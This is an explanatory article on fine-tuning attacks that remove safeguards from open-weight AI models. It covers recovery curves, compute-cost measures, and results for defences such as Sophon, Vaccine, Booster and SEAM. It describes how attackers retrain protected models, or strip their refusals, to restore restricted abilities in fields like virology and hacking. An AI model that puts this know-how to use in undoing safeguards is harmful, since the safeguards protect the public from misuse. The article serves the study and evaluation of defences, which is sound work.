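# Recovering a blocked capability by longer fine-tuning, and what the compute cost says about the safeguard

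## Protected models and the attacker who can keep training

A protected model is an AI model that its developer has altered before release so that it performs badly in one chosen field, called the restricted domain, and gains little there from further training. The restricted domain might be virology, breaking into computer systems, or identifying a person's ethnicity from a photograph. Such models are useful because developers publish many models in full, so anyone can download the files, run them on private hardware and keep training them. By December 2026, according to the Bulgarian news report *И в Китай се разтревожиха за безопасността*, the Chinese companies Alibaba and Tencent had released advanced models with reduced offensive hacking ability. A model counts as protected only if the reduction also survives attempts to reverse it. Researchers test this by training the model on material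 from the restricted domain, as an attacker would, and recording how quickly its performance there recovers.

### How training works

The attacker downloads the model's weights, which CBS News' *Open-weight AI models are more vulnerable to manipulation and can lack oversight* (October 2026) defines as the billions of numerical parameters that training adjusts and that represent what the model knows. In each training step, the training program takes a small batch of examples and measures how far the model's predictions are from the right answers (the loss). It then calculates which direction to change each weight to lower the loss, and updates all the weights accordingly. The learning rate sets the size of the update. The optimizer is the rule that turns the calculated directions into actual changes, for instance by averaging over recent steps to limit the effect of one unusual batch.

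In *A Few Steps Further*, Zloczower, Lenga and colleagues (2026) attacked open models by fine-tuning them on 9,000 examples for three epochs, where an epoch is one pass through the whole training set. Each step used eight examples, so one epoch took 1,125 steps and all three took 3,375.

Parts of the process are random, such as the order of the examples and the starting values of any added weights, and a number called the seed fixes these choices. Two attacks that differ only in their seed can produce different results, and this spread is called run-to-run variance. In *Sophon*, Deng, Pang and colleagues (2024) repeated each attack with five seeds and reported the mean and standard deviation, while Zloczower and colleagues used one seed per attack.

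Pre-training starts from random weights and uses a very large, general body of data. Fine-tuning continues from pre-trained weights on a much smaller dataset, so the model already has most of what it needs. In *Deep Ignorance*, O'Brien, Casper and colleagues (2025) pre-trained language models of 6.9 billion weights on 550 billion tokens (a token is a word or a piece of one). Their longest fine-tuning attack on those models used about 300 million tokens, or one for every 1,800 used in pre-training. A defender who builds a protected model is trying to remove the head start that pre-training gives in one domain and leave it intact in all others.

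### What the attacker controls

The attacker has the advantage of acting second. They can study the published weights before deciding how to attack, and by then the defender can no longer change those weights.

A company that runs its model on its own servers can correct a mistake. *Open Technical Problems in Open-Weight AI Model Risk Management* (Casper, O'Brien and colleagues, 2026) gives the example of OpenAI, which withdrew an update to GPT-4o in April 2025 after outside evaluators found it excessively flattering and apt to encourage self-harm. OpenAI cannot do the same with gpt-oss-120b, because it published the model's weights and people were downloading them more than three million times a month. A developer also cannot see what people do with their copies, and anyone running a copy can switch off the filters that screen its inputs and outputs. To account for this, the Chinese developer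 DeepSeek will test models it is considering releasing for public download with its online service's protections disabled, under a policy it published on 3 December 2026 (Exame, *IA chinesa pode barrar o download de suas tecnologias mais avançadas*, 2026).

An attacker with the weights chooses the training data, optimizer, learning rate and batch size, as well as which layers to update and how long to train. If one combination fails, the attacker can start again from a clean copy. The attack budget should therefore count all of the attacker's training, including failed runs.

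Of all these choices, training for longer takes the least skill. O'Brien and colleagues note that anyone able to run 100 steps of fine-tuning almost certainly has the hardware, code and expertise to run many more, and that a few thousand extra steps add very little cost. Casper and colleagues estimate that thousands of steps may take minutes and cost tens of dollars. That time looks too short, since the longest attacks in *Deep Ignorance* took about 17 hours on two high-end chips, but those 34 chip-hours would still be cheap.

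Data may be harder to get. O'Brien and colleagues attacked their models with documents from WMDP, a research collection on biology used as a proxy for weapons-related knowledge, and they note that its makers spent over $200,000 on the datasets and tests. A real attacker would need more dangerous material, and perhaps an expert to assemble it. This limits how many different examples the attacker has, but training for more epochs on the same documents takes only more compute.

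### Refusing and not knowing

As a simple safeguard, developers have trained most released chat models to decline certain requests, but the knowledge is still in the weights. CBS News quotes Peter Garraghan, founder of the AI security company Mindgard, as saying that every open-weight model has a version with its refusals removed. CBS News also counted more than 8,000 models on the sharing platform Hugging Face under the usual search term for these versions.

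Other safeguards aim to leave the model without the knowledge or skill in the first place. For their *Deep Ignorance* models, O'Brien and colleagues removed documents on dual-use biology from the pre-training data. The resulting models resisted up to 10,000 steps of fine-tuning on biothreat-related text, where earlier defences, which other researchers had added after pre-training, gave way within several hundred steps or fewer. Filtering out toxic or generally harmful text has not brought the same durability. O'Brien and colleagues suspect that the difference lies in what the attacker has to restore. A propensity, such as willingness to comply with a harmful request, needs no precise facts. Scientific knowledge is made of precise facts, and a model picks them up from a small share of its training documents. If they are right, an attacker facing a refusal has to change a habit, and an attacker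 facing an absence has to teach a subject. One would expect the two jobs to cost different amounts, so a result about one kind of safeguard should not be carried over to the other without fresh evidence. (Absence has a weakness of its own: the filtered models answered well once the relevant passage was in front of them.)

In an intermediate case, the knowledge is still in the weights but the model no longer displays it. Before any attack, such a model can score the same as one that lacks the knowledge, but retraining can distinguish them. *UNO* (2025), a paper on making image generators forget a category of picture, compares how much of the forgotten category returns during a short attack with how much appears in a model retrained without those pictures. On handwritten digits, the generators that had "forgotten" relearned less than the retrained model did. On celebrity faces, every one of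 them relearned more, which suggests that they had retained the information. A low score immediately after the alteration did not predict which result would follow.

Attackers can also use fine-tuning to add an ability that a model never had much of. OpenAI did this to its own model, gpt-oss, in August 2025. For *Estimating worst case frontier risks of open weight LLMs*, its researchers fine-tuned the model to be as capable as they could make it in biology and cybersecurity. An attacker can therefore start from a model that lacks the relevant knowledge, but will need more training to reach the same capability.

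### Three curves, and two ways to read them

The basic record of an attack is a recovery curve, which plots performance in the restricted domain against the attack budget, measured in epochs, steps, tokens or arithmetic operations. The curve alone doesn't show how strong the safeguard is. If a protected model classifies 12% of test images correctly after ten epochs, the safeguard may be strong, or the task may be too hard for any model to learn in ten epochs.

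Two further curves settle this. One comes from running the same attack on the original model, before protection, and shows what the attacker could have achieved without the safeguard. The other is the from-scratch baseline, which shows what the attacker can achieve by training a randomly initialized model on only the attacker's data. Deng and colleagues use both, and count an attack as a partial success when fine-tuning the protected model beats training from scratch but falls short of fine-tuning the original.

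There are then two ways to measure the distance between curves. One can fix the budget and compare performance, which is the vertical gap. Or one can fix a target level, the performance at which the attacker counts as having succeeded, and compare the budgets needed to reach it, which is the horizontal gap. Henderson, Mitchell and colleagues (2022), in *Self-Destructing Models*, defined both, with a randomly initialised model as the reference. Their vertical measure, for an attacker with $n$ examples, is

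$$\mathcal{E}^{n}_{data}(\theta) = \max_{f} M(f(\theta, D_n)) - \max_{f} M(f(\theta^{r}, D_n))$$

Here $\theta$ stands for the released weights, $\theta^{r}$ for random ones, $D_n$ for the attacker's data and $M$ for performance. The maximum runs over the training procedures $f$ that the attacker can afford to try, so the formula compares the best attack found on each side. Their horizontal measure, for a target level $p$, is the computing that the released weights save:

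$$\mathcal{E}^{p}_{compute}(\theta) = C(\theta^{r}, p) - C(\theta, p)$$

where $C$ is the cost of reaching $p$. If either quantity is zero or below, the released weights give the attacker no head start by that measure. Henderson and colleagues tested only the vertical one and left computing costs to later work.

Researchers often express the horizontal gap as a cost multiplier, which is the budget needed from the protected model divided by the budget needed from a stated reference. In *DETER*, Glarou and Jaggi (2026) report a multiplier of about 20 for medical knowledge in a language model with one billion weights. The protected model needed 2.09 million tokens of fine-tuning, and the reference needed 0.10 million. Their reference is a model trained on data with the medical documents filtered out, and the target is the loss of an unfiltered model before any attack. A different reference would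 give a different multiplier for the same 2.09 million tokens.

The vertical and horizontal readings can lead to different conclusions about the same safeguard. The invented figures below show percentage accuracy in the restricted domain, on a task where guessing scores 10%.

| Epochs of attack | Original model | From-scratch baseline | Protected model |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 45 | 20 | 10 |
| 5 | 78 | 40 | 10 |
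| 10 | 82 | 50 | 12 |
| 15 | 84 | 57 | 55 |
| 20 | 85 | 62 | 74 |
| 40 | 85 | 70 | 82 |

The protected model passes a target level of 70% by epoch 20, while the from-scratch baseline reaches it only at epoch 40. The multiplier against starting from scratch is therefore about one half, and the attacker does better to keep the protected model. A tester who stops at ten epochs would probably conclude that the safeguard is very strong and that the attacker should start from scratch, because at that point the protected model is 70 points below the original and 38 points below the from-scratch baseline. The two conclusions differ because of a late-stage gain, a rise that begins only after a long flat stretch of the curve.

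The disagreement can also run the other way. The protected model reached 82% at epoch 40, while the original reached it by epoch 10, so protection quadrupled the training an attacker needs to get to that level. A tester who compared the two models only at epoch 40 would see a gap of three points and conclude that the safeguard had gone.

Comparing curves from different papers is harder still. *TamperBench* (2026), a toolkit for running many attacks under common conditions, was built because studies differ in their attacks, their assumptions about the attacker and their metrics. Steps also differ in how much data they cover. A step in the *Deep Ignorance* attacks covered 16 passages of up to 2,048 tokens each, while a step in those of Zloczower and colleagues covered eight prompts with their answers. Tamper resistance, the amount of fine-tuning a safeguard withstands before the attacker reaches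 the target level, is therefore hard to interpret when given only as a number of steps.

### The ceiling

No change to a model's weights can force an attacker to do more work than training a new model from scratch. Deng and colleagues describe this as the attacker's worst case, because an attacker who finds the protected model a worse starting point than random weights can start from random weights instead. Henderson and colleagues concede that an attacker can also escape the defense by resetting parts of the protected network, in the extreme most of it, though this loses much of the expensive pre-training. Casper and colleagues say that an attacker can undo any model's safeguards with enough fine-tuning on enough data, and that a defender can only hope to make the work sufficiently onerous.

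The ceiling is the compute needed to train a replacement, and it depends on the model. It may be low for a small image classifier, because the attacker's own pictures can be enough to train a usable one. A language model trained from random weights on 300 million tokens of biology would be poor, and replacing the one in *Deep Ignorance* would take closer to the 550 billion tokens used in its pre-training. For language models, the from-scratch baseline, which uses only the attacker's data, is therefore far below the compute needed to build a real substitute. An attacker who can find a comparable, unaltered model may not need to do either kind of training.

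Researchers have drawn three conclusions from curves like these. By the standard Deng and colleagues set for their method, Sophon, a safeguard works if breaking it takes more compute than training a model from scratch. Zloczower and colleagues argue from 72 attacks on defended models that a safeguard only delays an attacker if its resistance fades with longer training. The work of Glarou and Jaggi fits a third view, that resistance is a matter of degree and should be raised during pre-training.

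## The view that a safeguard holds if breaking it costs more than starting from scratch

An attacker with enough data can always train a model from scratch, so a published model helps only if fine-tuning it takes less compute or gives a better result. If the defender alters the model so that fine-tuning does neither, a sensible attacker won't use it and is in the same position as if the developer had published nothing. Deng and colleagues write that once fine-tuning takes more compute than training from scratch, the adversary "will have no incentive to fine-tune the pre-trained model".

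On this view, a safeguard can hold even if an attacker could eventually recover the capability by fine-tuning the protected model, as long as training a new model from scratch would get there sooner. The defender also doesn't need to know how much compute the attacker has, because starting from scratch would take less compute for any attacker.

### Lowering accuracy without resisting training

The earliest method in this line had a commercial purpose. Wang, Xu and colleagues (2021), in *Non-Transferable Learning*, wanted to stop customers from using a model on data its owner had not authorized. Their example is a company that trains a recommendation system on adults' data and wants it to be useless for teenagers. Ordinary training tends to produce a model that also works on similar data from elsewhere, and they changed the training to take that away. They minimized

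$$L_{ntl} = L_S - \min(\beta,\ \alpha \cdot L_A \cdot L_{dis})$$

where $L_S$ is the model's error on the data it should handle and $L_A$ is its error on the restricted domain. $L_{dis}$ grows with the distance between the model's internal representations of the two domains, and $\alpha$ is a scaling factor. Because of the minus sign, training lowers the total by making the model worse on restricted data. The cap $\beta$ stops that term from swamping the rest.

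Wang and colleagues added the distance term to prevent a simple attack. They reasoned that if the representations stayed similar, someone could restore accuracy by retraining only the final layers on a few labelled examples.

On five collections of digit images, non-transferable learning cut accuracy on the restricted collection to roughly the level of guessing and lowered accuracy on the permitted one by one or two points. For example, a model trained in the ordinary way on digits with busy backgrounds recognized 91.3% of those digits and 97.0% of plain handwritten ones. With non-transferable learning, it recognized 89.2% and 11.7%. In a variant that blocked every domain except the authorized one, the best accuracy on unauthorized data was 42.7%, which Wang and colleagues thought low enough to discourage people from using the model. That is already an argument about incentives, though it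 concerns users who don't modify the model.

They also tried six methods for removing a model's watermark, several of which involve further training, and accuracy on the restricted domain stayed low. But according to *Toward Robust Non-Transferable Learning* (Hong, Xiang and Liu, 2025), the attacker in these tests had data from the permitted domain, and most work on non-transferable learning ignored attackers who train on data from the restricted domain.

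Deng and colleagues ran the missing test by fine-tuning a non-transferable model and an unprotected one in the same way. The non-transferable model classified 10.3% of restricted pictures correctly before the attack, 72.5% after five epochs of fine-tuning and 84.4% after 20. The unprotected model reached 84.8%, so the defence added a few epochs to the attack at most.

### Making the attacker's cost the goal

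In *Self-Destructing Models*, Henderson and colleagues instead wanted a last layer of defence in the weights themselves, so that an adversary "would rather start from scratch than use the pretrained model". They had reviewed the usual ways of controlling who uses a model, such as licences and access on request, and concluded that none of these helps once the weights are in circulation. Meta, for example, had given its LLaMA model only to approved applicants, but it leaked.

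Henderson and colleagues' method, meta-learned adversarial censoring, searches for starting weights from which a model learns one particular task badly. It adapts a 2017 technique, which co-author Chelsea Finn helped develop, for finding weights from which a model learns new tasks quickly. In each round, they fine-tuned a copy of the model on the harmful task for up to 16 steps and measured its performance along the way. They then adjusted the original weights so that the same fine-tuning would have been less effective, while also training them on a task they wanted the model to keep. Meanwhile, they improved the simulated attacker's learning rate and final layer so that the model was trained against a competent attack.

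On a task with two possible answers, a model that is always wrong is as useful to an attacker as one that is always right, because the attacker can swap the labels. So before the simulated attacker was scored, its outputs were corrected in the way that would help it most.

Using short professional biographies, Henderson and colleagues wanted to train a model that could identify a person's profession but couldn't learn to identify their gender. They first replaced the pronouns with "they" and "their". With the original pronouns, even a randomly initialized model learned to identify gender with over 90% accuracy from ten examples, so pre-training gave almost no advantage to remove. They trained BERT-tiny, a very small language model, for 50,000 rounds.

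They then gave the attacker 50 attempts, varying the learning rate, batch size, number of steps (up to 1,000) and which layers were frozen. They repeated this search six times with different seeds and data. They also let the attacker choose among the attempts using the same data they used to measure final performance, which favours the attacker.

The blocked model did almost exactly as badly as a randomly initialized one, however many examples the attacker had. An older method, which strips information about gender from the model but doesn't simulate fine-tuning, made no visible difference once the attacker had trained the model. This comparison suggests that the simulated fine-tuning produced the resistance, and that 16 simulated steps were enough to resist an attack many times longer. The blocked model remained good at identifying professions. However, the experiment used only one tiny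 model and one pair of tasks, and Henderson and colleagues presented it as a first step.

### How Sophon works

Deng and colleagues, at Zhejiang University and Ant Group, applied the idea to larger image models and presented the result at the IEEE Symposium on Security and Privacy in 2024. Their method, Sophon, starts from an existing pre-trained model and looks for new weights $\theta$ that solve

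$$\min_{\theta}\ -\mathbb{E}_{x\sim \mathcal{D}_A,\,\phi\sim\Phi}\ \mathcal{L}\big(\phi(f_\theta(x))\big)\ +\ \mu\cdot\mathbb{E}_{x\sim \mathcal{D}_S}\ \mathcal{L}\big(f_\theta(x)\big)$$

Here $f_\theta$ is the model, $\mathcal{D}_A$ is data from the restricted domain, $\mathcal{D}_S$ is data from the original task and $\mathcal{L}$ is the error. An attacker might choose any fine-tuning procedure $\phi$ from the set $\Phi$. The term with the minus sign makes the error large on restricted data *after* fine-tuning. The other term keeps the error small on the original task, and $\mu$ sets the balance between them.

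No formula gives the result of fine-tuning, so the defender has to fine-tune a model to find out. In each round, the program copies the current model, picks a learning rate from five values between $10^{-6}$ and $10^{-2}$ and a batch size between 50 and 250, and fine-tunes the copy on pictures from the restricted domain. The copy either keeps its final layer or gets a new one with random values. The simulated attacker always updates every layer and uses Adam, an optimizer that adapts the update size separately for each weight.

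The copy goes through 50 such updates, and after each one the program tests it on a separate batch of restricted pictures. The errors add up to

$$E = \sum_{i}\ \sum_{k=1}^{50} w_{ik}\, e_{ik}$$

where $e_{ik}$ is the error of simulated attack $i$ after its $k$-th update and $w_{ik}$ says how much that test counts. The program then discards the copy and changes the real weights in a direction that should make the same attack go worse.

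Calculating that direction exactly requires tracing how a small change in the released weights carries through all 50 updates, which takes a lot of compute. Deng and colleagues used a first-order approximation, which ignores how the released weights affect the path of the fine-tuning. They acknowledge that this may make the method less accurate.

Changing the weights this way would soon damage the model's ordinary abilities, so after each round of suppression, the program does a normal training step on a batch of data from the original task. The two kinds of round alternate 800 times. With three simulated attacks per round, one on each of three processors, that comes to about 120,000 simulated updates.

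The aim is to leave the model in what Deng and colleagues call a hard-to-escape local optimum. If no small step from the released weights helps much with the restricted task, the attacker's training program has no direction to follow toward the much better weights that exist further away. Deng and colleagues simulated attacks of 50 updates as a stand-in for training until the model stops improving. Their real attacks lasted 5,000 steps by default, 100 times as long, so they needed experiments to find out whether the model would stay in the local optimum.

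### Why the usual loss function fails in reverse

The obvious way to make a classifier worse is to run ordinary training backwards, maximizing the loss that training normally minimizes. For classifiers this is usually cross-entropy, the negative logarithm of the probability that the model gives to the right class. Let $z_i$ be the model's raw score for class $i$ and $\hat{y}_i$ the probability it assigns to that class, and let $y_i$ be 1 for the right class and 0 for the others. The gradient, which determines the size and direction of each update, is

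$$\frac{\partial \mathcal{L}_{CE}}{\partial z_i} = \hat{y}_i - y_i$$

In normal training, the gradient shrinks as the model improves, so the process settles down. In reverse, the gradient grows as the defender gets closer to the goal. When the model gives the right class a probability of 0.9, the gradient on that class has size 0.1, but by the time the probability is down to 0.01, it has grown to 0.99. The updates grow with it, and cross-entropy has no upper limit that would stop them. Deng and colleagues show five runs that failed this way, with the loss either jumping abruptly or growing until the computer could no longer represent it as a number. Wang and colleagues had used their cap to guard against a similar problem.

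Sophon instead gives the defender something to minimize. One option is the inverse cross-entropy, the negative logarithm of one minus the right class's probability. If class 1 is the right one, its gradient is

$$\frac{\partial \mathcal{L}_{ICE}}{\partial z_i} = \begin{cases} \hat{y}_1, & i = 1 \\[4pt] -\dfrac{\hat{y}_i\,\hat{y}_1}{1-\hat{y}_1}, & i \neq 1 \end{cases}$$

Everything here goes to zero as $\hat{y}_1$ does. At a probability of 0.01, the gradient on the correct class is 0.01, compared with 0.99 under cross-entropy.

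The alternative is to train the model towards a uniform target, in which each of the $C$ classes gets the same probability. That gradient is

$$\frac{\partial \mathcal{L}_{KLU}}{\partial z_i} = \hat{y}_i - \frac{1}{C}$$

which vanishes once the model is spreading its bets evenly. Deng and colleagues used the two losses more than 200 times and saw no instability.

Inverse cross-entropy needs labelled pictures and suppresses only the task those labels define. A defender could use it to stop a model from sorting faces by race while still letting it learn to sort them by gender. The uniform target needs no labels and suppresses every classification of the same pictures.

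### Results after 20 epochs

For the main test, Deng and colleagues pre-trained CAFormer, an image classifier with 53.9 million weights, on ImageNette, a set of images of ten easily distinguished kinds of object. The restricted domain was CIFAR-10, which contains small photographs of animals and vehicles in ten classes. The default attack ran for 20 epochs of 250 steps each and used the Momentum optimizer, which averages over recent updates but, unlike Adam, applies the same learning rate to every weight. The figures below are percentages of CIFAR-10 test pictures classified correctly, averaged over five seeds.

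| Starting point | What the attacker trains | Epoch 1 | Epoch 5 | Epoch 10 | Epoch 20 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Random weights | All layers | 49.1 | 59.5 | 60.6 | 62.7 |
| Original model | All layers | 42.8 | 78.5 | 82.4 | 84.8 |
| Original model | All layers, with a new final layer | 43.1 | 79.1 | 83.4 | 85.1 |
| Original model | A new final layer only | 13.5 | 28.5 | 37.3 | 44.5 |
| Protected model | All layers | 10.0 | 10.5 | 13.0 | 15.2 |
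| Protected model | All layers, with a new final layer | 10.0 | 10.4 | 11.1 | 13.3 |
| Protected model | A new final layer only | 10.0 | 10.0 | 10.0 | 10.4 |

After 20 epochs, the protected model's accuracy was 10.4% to 15.2%, depending on the attack, while the model trained from random weights had passed 49% in its first epoch. In this test, an attacker who wanted 49% accuracy would have needed more than 20 times as many epochs starting from the protected model as from random weights.

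The safeguard lowered accuracy on the original task from 99.6% to 96.2%, which means the error rate rose from 0.4% to 3.8%. The non-transferable model in the same comparison was less accurate, at 90.2%.

Deng and colleagues say that they split each restricted dataset in half, so that the defender and the attacker trained on different pictures. (Their step counts don't quite fit this. At the default batch size, 250 steps cover 50,000 pictures, which is the whole CIFAR-10 training set.)

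Deng and colleagues also varied the attack's batch size and learning rate. With batches of 50 pictures, the protected model's accuracy was still 9.9% after 20 epochs, or 20,000 updates. At learning rates from $5\times10^{-6}$ to $10^{-3}$, its accuracy never rose above about 10%. At $10^{-2}$, which they consider too high for fine-tuning, accuracy averaged 39.2% but varied widely between runs.

In some of these tests accuracy was about 1%, far below the 10% expected from guessing. A model with no information about the ten classes would be unlikely to avoid the right one so reliably, so it probably retained some. Henderson and colleagues had designed their correction step to rule out this kind of success.

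### Other pictures, other models

The same pattern appeared with four other restricted datasets and four other classifier designs. The last column in this table is the original model's accuracy minus the accuracy with random weights, which is how much an attacker loses by starting from scratch instead of fine-tuning. All other figures are percentage accuracy after 20 epochs.

| Restricted data and model | Random weights | Original model | Protected model | Lost by starting from scratch |
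|---|---|---|---|---|
| CINIC (objects), CAFormer | 51.3 | 74.4 | 8.8 | 23.1 |
| STL (objects), CAFormer | 46.3 | 71.7 | 11.0 | 25.4 |
| SVHN (house numbers), CAFormer | 84.8 | 93.2 | 19.6 | 8.4 |
| MNIST (handwritten digits), CAFormer | 98.4 | 99.0 | 11.8 | 0.6 |
| CIFAR-10, ResNet-50 | 61.5 | 70.9 | 16.7 | 9.4 |
| CIFAR-10, ResNet-34 | 70.0 | 73.4 | 11.9 | 3.4 |
| CIFAR-10, ResNet-18 | 72.1 | 71.5 | 12.0 | None |
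| CIFAR-10, VGG | 78.8 | 84.6 | 18.0 | 5.8 |

All eight safeguards held by the standard of the incentive argument, because every protected model finished far below the one trained from random weights. Accuracy on house numbers stayed at 19.6% from the first epoch to the last, which is what a model would score by answering "1" every time.

The results in the last column are less favorable to Sophon, but the problem is with the standard. A safeguard can only take away the benefit of pre-training, which was small in some of these tests. Pre-training added 0.6 points for handwritten digits and nothing for ResNet-18. The *unprotected* ResNet-18 therefore already met the standard, since an attacker would have done slightly better by starting from scratch. A pass is informative only where the original model gives a substantial head start, as CAFormer did on photographs of objects.

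Even there, an attacker who starts from scratch can choose a different architecture. VGG trained on CIFAR-10 from random weights reached 78.8%, only about six points below what fine-tuning the original CAFormer would have given. This makes the protected CAFormer even less attractive, which is consistent with the argument, but it also means the attacker lost less to the protection than the main comparison suggests.

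Deng and colleagues also protected an image generator, a diffusion model that learns to predict the random noise in a corrupted picture so that a program can remove it. They had pre-trained it on CIFAR-100, a collection of pictures of everyday objects, and the restricted domain was photographs of celebrities' faces. To suppress this domain, they trained the model to predict no noise on faces, because the gradient of that loss also fades as the defender succeeds. The protected generator's error on faces started at 0.990 and fell to 0.705 after 20 epochs, compared with 0.479 for a generator trained from scratch. It could still hardly clean up a face, though its error was still falling when the test ended. Its error on the original pictures rose from 0.478 to 0.500.

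Sophon has proved harder to reproduce than these tables might suggest. Hong and colleagues tested it in a benchmark where a VGG classifier had to work on one of two similar photo collections and fail on the other. Before any attack, their Sophon model scored only 69.5% on the permitted pictures, compared with 88.2% for ordinary training, and already scored 24.8% on the restricted ones. After at most 50 epochs of fine-tuning on a tenth of the training data, it reached 72.9% on the restricted pictures. The non-transferable model of Wang and colleagues, which had collapsed in the earlier comparison, got no higher than 37.8% under the same attacks. Because the Sophon model performed poorly even before the attacks, this is weak evidence about how long good protection lasts, but better evidence that good protection is hard to achieve. Hong and colleagues also complain that the method needs an extremely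 high number of training epochs. *Model Immunization Cannot Reliably Protect Models from Harmful Adaptation* (Li, Wang and colleagues, 2026) did not test Sophon, but found that four other methods weakened when the attacker's choices differed from those the defender had simulated.

### The incentive argument in 2024

In 2024, supporters of this view had a clear standard and a method that appeared to meet it on several datasets and designs. They could also say that the method resisted thousands of real fine-tuning updates, although the defender had simulated only 50.

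Few attackers could afford to train a large language model from scratch, so researchers needed a different version of the argument for these models. In *Immunization against harmful fine-tuning attacks*, Rosati and colleagues (2024) based theirs on the attacker's budget. They call a model's resistance strong if no amount of training makes the model more harmful than a threshold set by the defender, and weak if crossing that threshold takes at least a certain number of training steps. In practice, the defender aims to make that number too expensive for the attacker. They assume the attacker cannot pay for pre-training, and leave it to controls on computing hardware to deal with attackers who can.

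A safeguard can fail the from-scratch standard and still pass the budget standard. Unlocking a language model might take far less compute than training a replacement, but still more than most attackers can obtain. However, the budget standard requires the defender to guess how much compute attackers can obtain, which the from-scratch standard does not.

Rosati and colleagues also suggest that a protected model should remain easy to fine-tune for harmless purposes. Otherwise ordinary users would have a reason to break the safeguard too. Deng and colleagues did not make this a design goal. They asked only that the model keep its accuracy on the original task.

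The conference's programme committee accepted the Sophon paper but noted that an attacker who ended above the from-scratch baseline would have partly succeeded. With three other optimizers, accuracy had begun to climb late in the 20-epoch attacks. When Deng and colleagues extended those attacks to 50 epochs, two of the three ended above the from-scratch model on average. They replied that the attacker would have put in ten times the effort to reach that accuracy.

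## The view that resistance which fades with longer training is only a delay

Deng and colleagues counted the tenfold effort as a burden on the attacker. On the view that Zloczower and colleagues defend, the same result is a warning about the defence, because nothing stopped the attacker from making that effort. They argue that resistance at one training budget is no evidence of resistance at a larger one. The attacker chooses a budget after the defender has acted, and can train for longer than the 500 or 5,000 steps a tester might have used.

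*Immunization against harmful fine-tuning attacks* had already raised this worry in 2024. It acknowledged that its own experiment was too short to establish even weak resistance, and called for much longer runs to find the step at which protection ends. Zloczower and colleagues ran longer attacks on several defences and proposed a reason to expect protection to wear off.

People who hold this view argue that the defender's loss function penalizes drift towards harmful behaviour only while the defender is training the model. Once the weights are public, the attacker trains the model with a loss function that has no such penalty. The defence then determines only where the attacker starts, and each training step can move the model further from that point.

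### Two strategies and four kinds of loss

Zloczower and colleagues surveyed fifteen recent defences for language models and sorted them by strategy. Twelve use what they call anchoring, which tries to hold the model to its safe behaviour so that harmful training teaches it little. The other three use self-destruction. They let harmful training proceed but try to make it ruin the model's general abilities, so that the attacker ends up with something useless. (Henderson and colleagues' "self-destructing" models count as anchored in this scheme, since their method blocks only one task.)

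The survey also sorts the defences into four templates by the loss the defender minimizes. In the simplified versions below, $L_{safe}$ is the loss on safe answers, $L_H$ is the loss on harmful ones, and $\lambda$ is the weight on the extra term.

**Bounded perturbation.** A method called Vaccine trains the model to stay safe while something disturbs its internal representations:

$$\min_{\theta}\ \max_{\|\delta\|\le\rho}\ L_{safe}(\theta,\delta)$$

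Here $\delta$ is a disturbance added at every layer, and training uses the worst one of size $\rho$ or less. If harmful fine-tuning shifts the representations by less than $\rho$, the model should still refuse. But $\rho$ is fixed before release, and the shift can keep growing for as long as the attacker trains.

**Scrambled representations.** RepNoise pushes the model's activations on harmful text towards random noise, to leave less structure for an attacker's training to exploit:

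$$\min_{\theta}\ L_{safe}(\theta)+\lambda\sum_{\ell} D\big(h_\ell(x_H;\theta),\,z\big)$$

Here $h_\ell$ denotes the activations of layer $\ell$ on harmful text $x_H$, $z$ is the noise, and $D$ measures how far apart $h_\ell$ and $z$ are. The added term applies only to the activations during the defender's training, and later fine-tuning changes them.

**Simulated attack.** Sophon would belong here, although it is not among the fifteen. Booster is a much cheaper relative that simulates a single step:

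$$\min_{\theta}\ L_{safe}(\theta)+\lambda\left[L_H(\theta)-L_H\!\left(\theta-\rho\,\frac{\nabla L_H(\theta)}{\|\nabla L_H(\theta)\|}\right)\right]$$

The bracketed term is what an attacker gains from one step of length $\rho$ in the most useful direction. For a small step it is approximately $\rho\,\|\nabla L_H(\theta)\|$, so minimizing it flattens the harmful loss around the released weights. The attacker's first steps then achieve little, but the formula does not keep the loss flat farther from those weights.

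**Coupling.** SEAM, a self-destruction method, sets harmful and harmless learning against each other:

$$\min_{\theta}\ L_{safe}(\theta)+\lambda\,\cos\big(\nabla L_H(\theta),\,\nabla L_B(\theta)\big)$$

where $L_B$ is the loss on benign tasks. When the attacker takes a small step of size $\eta$ down the harmful gradient, the benign loss changes by about $-\eta\,\nabla L_H\cdot\nabla L_B$. If the defender has made the cosine negative, that change is an increase, and the model gets worse at ordinary work. Both gradients turn as the weights move, however, and the coupling may not survive the trip.

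In each case the defender has prepared for a finite attacker. Li and colleagues first tried to remedy this by simulating a wider range of attackers. They prepared a defence for several wordings of the attacker's prompts, but other wordings still weakened it. Matching the attacker's learning rate did not restore protection either.

This explains why protection might end, but it doesn't show that it must or predict when. Sophon resisted attacks far longer than the simulated ones, so a defense built on a finite model of the attacker can sometimes protect against much longer attacks. Experiments are needed to measure how long the protection lasts.

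### Seventy-two attacks

Zloczower and colleagues tested six of the fifteen defences. Vaccine, VAA and an adapted unlearning method use bounded perturbations, and VAA also gives extra weight to the safety examples a model forgets most easily. Booster and CTRAP simulate an attack. CTRAP is also a self-destruction method: the defender takes one harmful step, then trains the resulting model to answer ordinary conversation with a fixed error token. SDD is a coupling method that pairs harmful prompts with well-written but irrelevant answers.

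They applied each defence to four language models with seven or eight billion parameters: Llama-2, Llama-3.1, Qwen3 and Zephyr. They then attacked every defended model at three learning rates, which makes 72 runs, and attacked the four undefended models the same way for comparison. Each run lasted the full three epochs.

At 21 points in each run, from the first step to the last, they gave the model 1,000 harmful requests it had not seen in training. A second model scored each reply from 0 to 1 for how useful it would be to the person asking. They also measured general capability by average accuracy on 600 multiple-choice questions from four standard tests.

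In all 72 defended runs, harmfulness was higher at the end than at release, by an average of 0.372. That is a large part of what this attack could be expected to achieve, since the undefended Llama-3.1 reached only 0.528 at the highest learning rate.

The count of 72 out of 72 is weaker evidence against the defences than it seems, because it includes any increase, however small. The smallest was 0.022, and only a nearly perfect defence would show no increase after 27,000 presentations of harmful examples. The Llama-3.1 results are stronger evidence. At the highest learning rate, the six defended versions finished between 0.515 and 0.527, all within 0.013 of the undefended model, so by the end of those runs it made almost no difference which defence the developer had chosen, or whether there was one.

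VAA on Zephyr was the clear exception, since its harmfulness never rose above 0.069 at any of the three learning rates. Its capability score was also the lowest published for Zephyr, and the defence had caused most of that loss before the attack began. At release, the undefended Zephyr answered 66.4% of the capability questions correctly, while the VAA version answered 42.5%. That 24-point loss would affect every ordinary user, even if nobody ever attacked the model.

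Zloczower and colleagues don't claim that longer training would eventually have overcome VAA on Zephyr. They acknowledge that their objection to earlier tests also applies to this exception, because their longest attack had a finite budget too. VAA may have been a durable defence of a weakened model, or a fourth epoch might have broken it.

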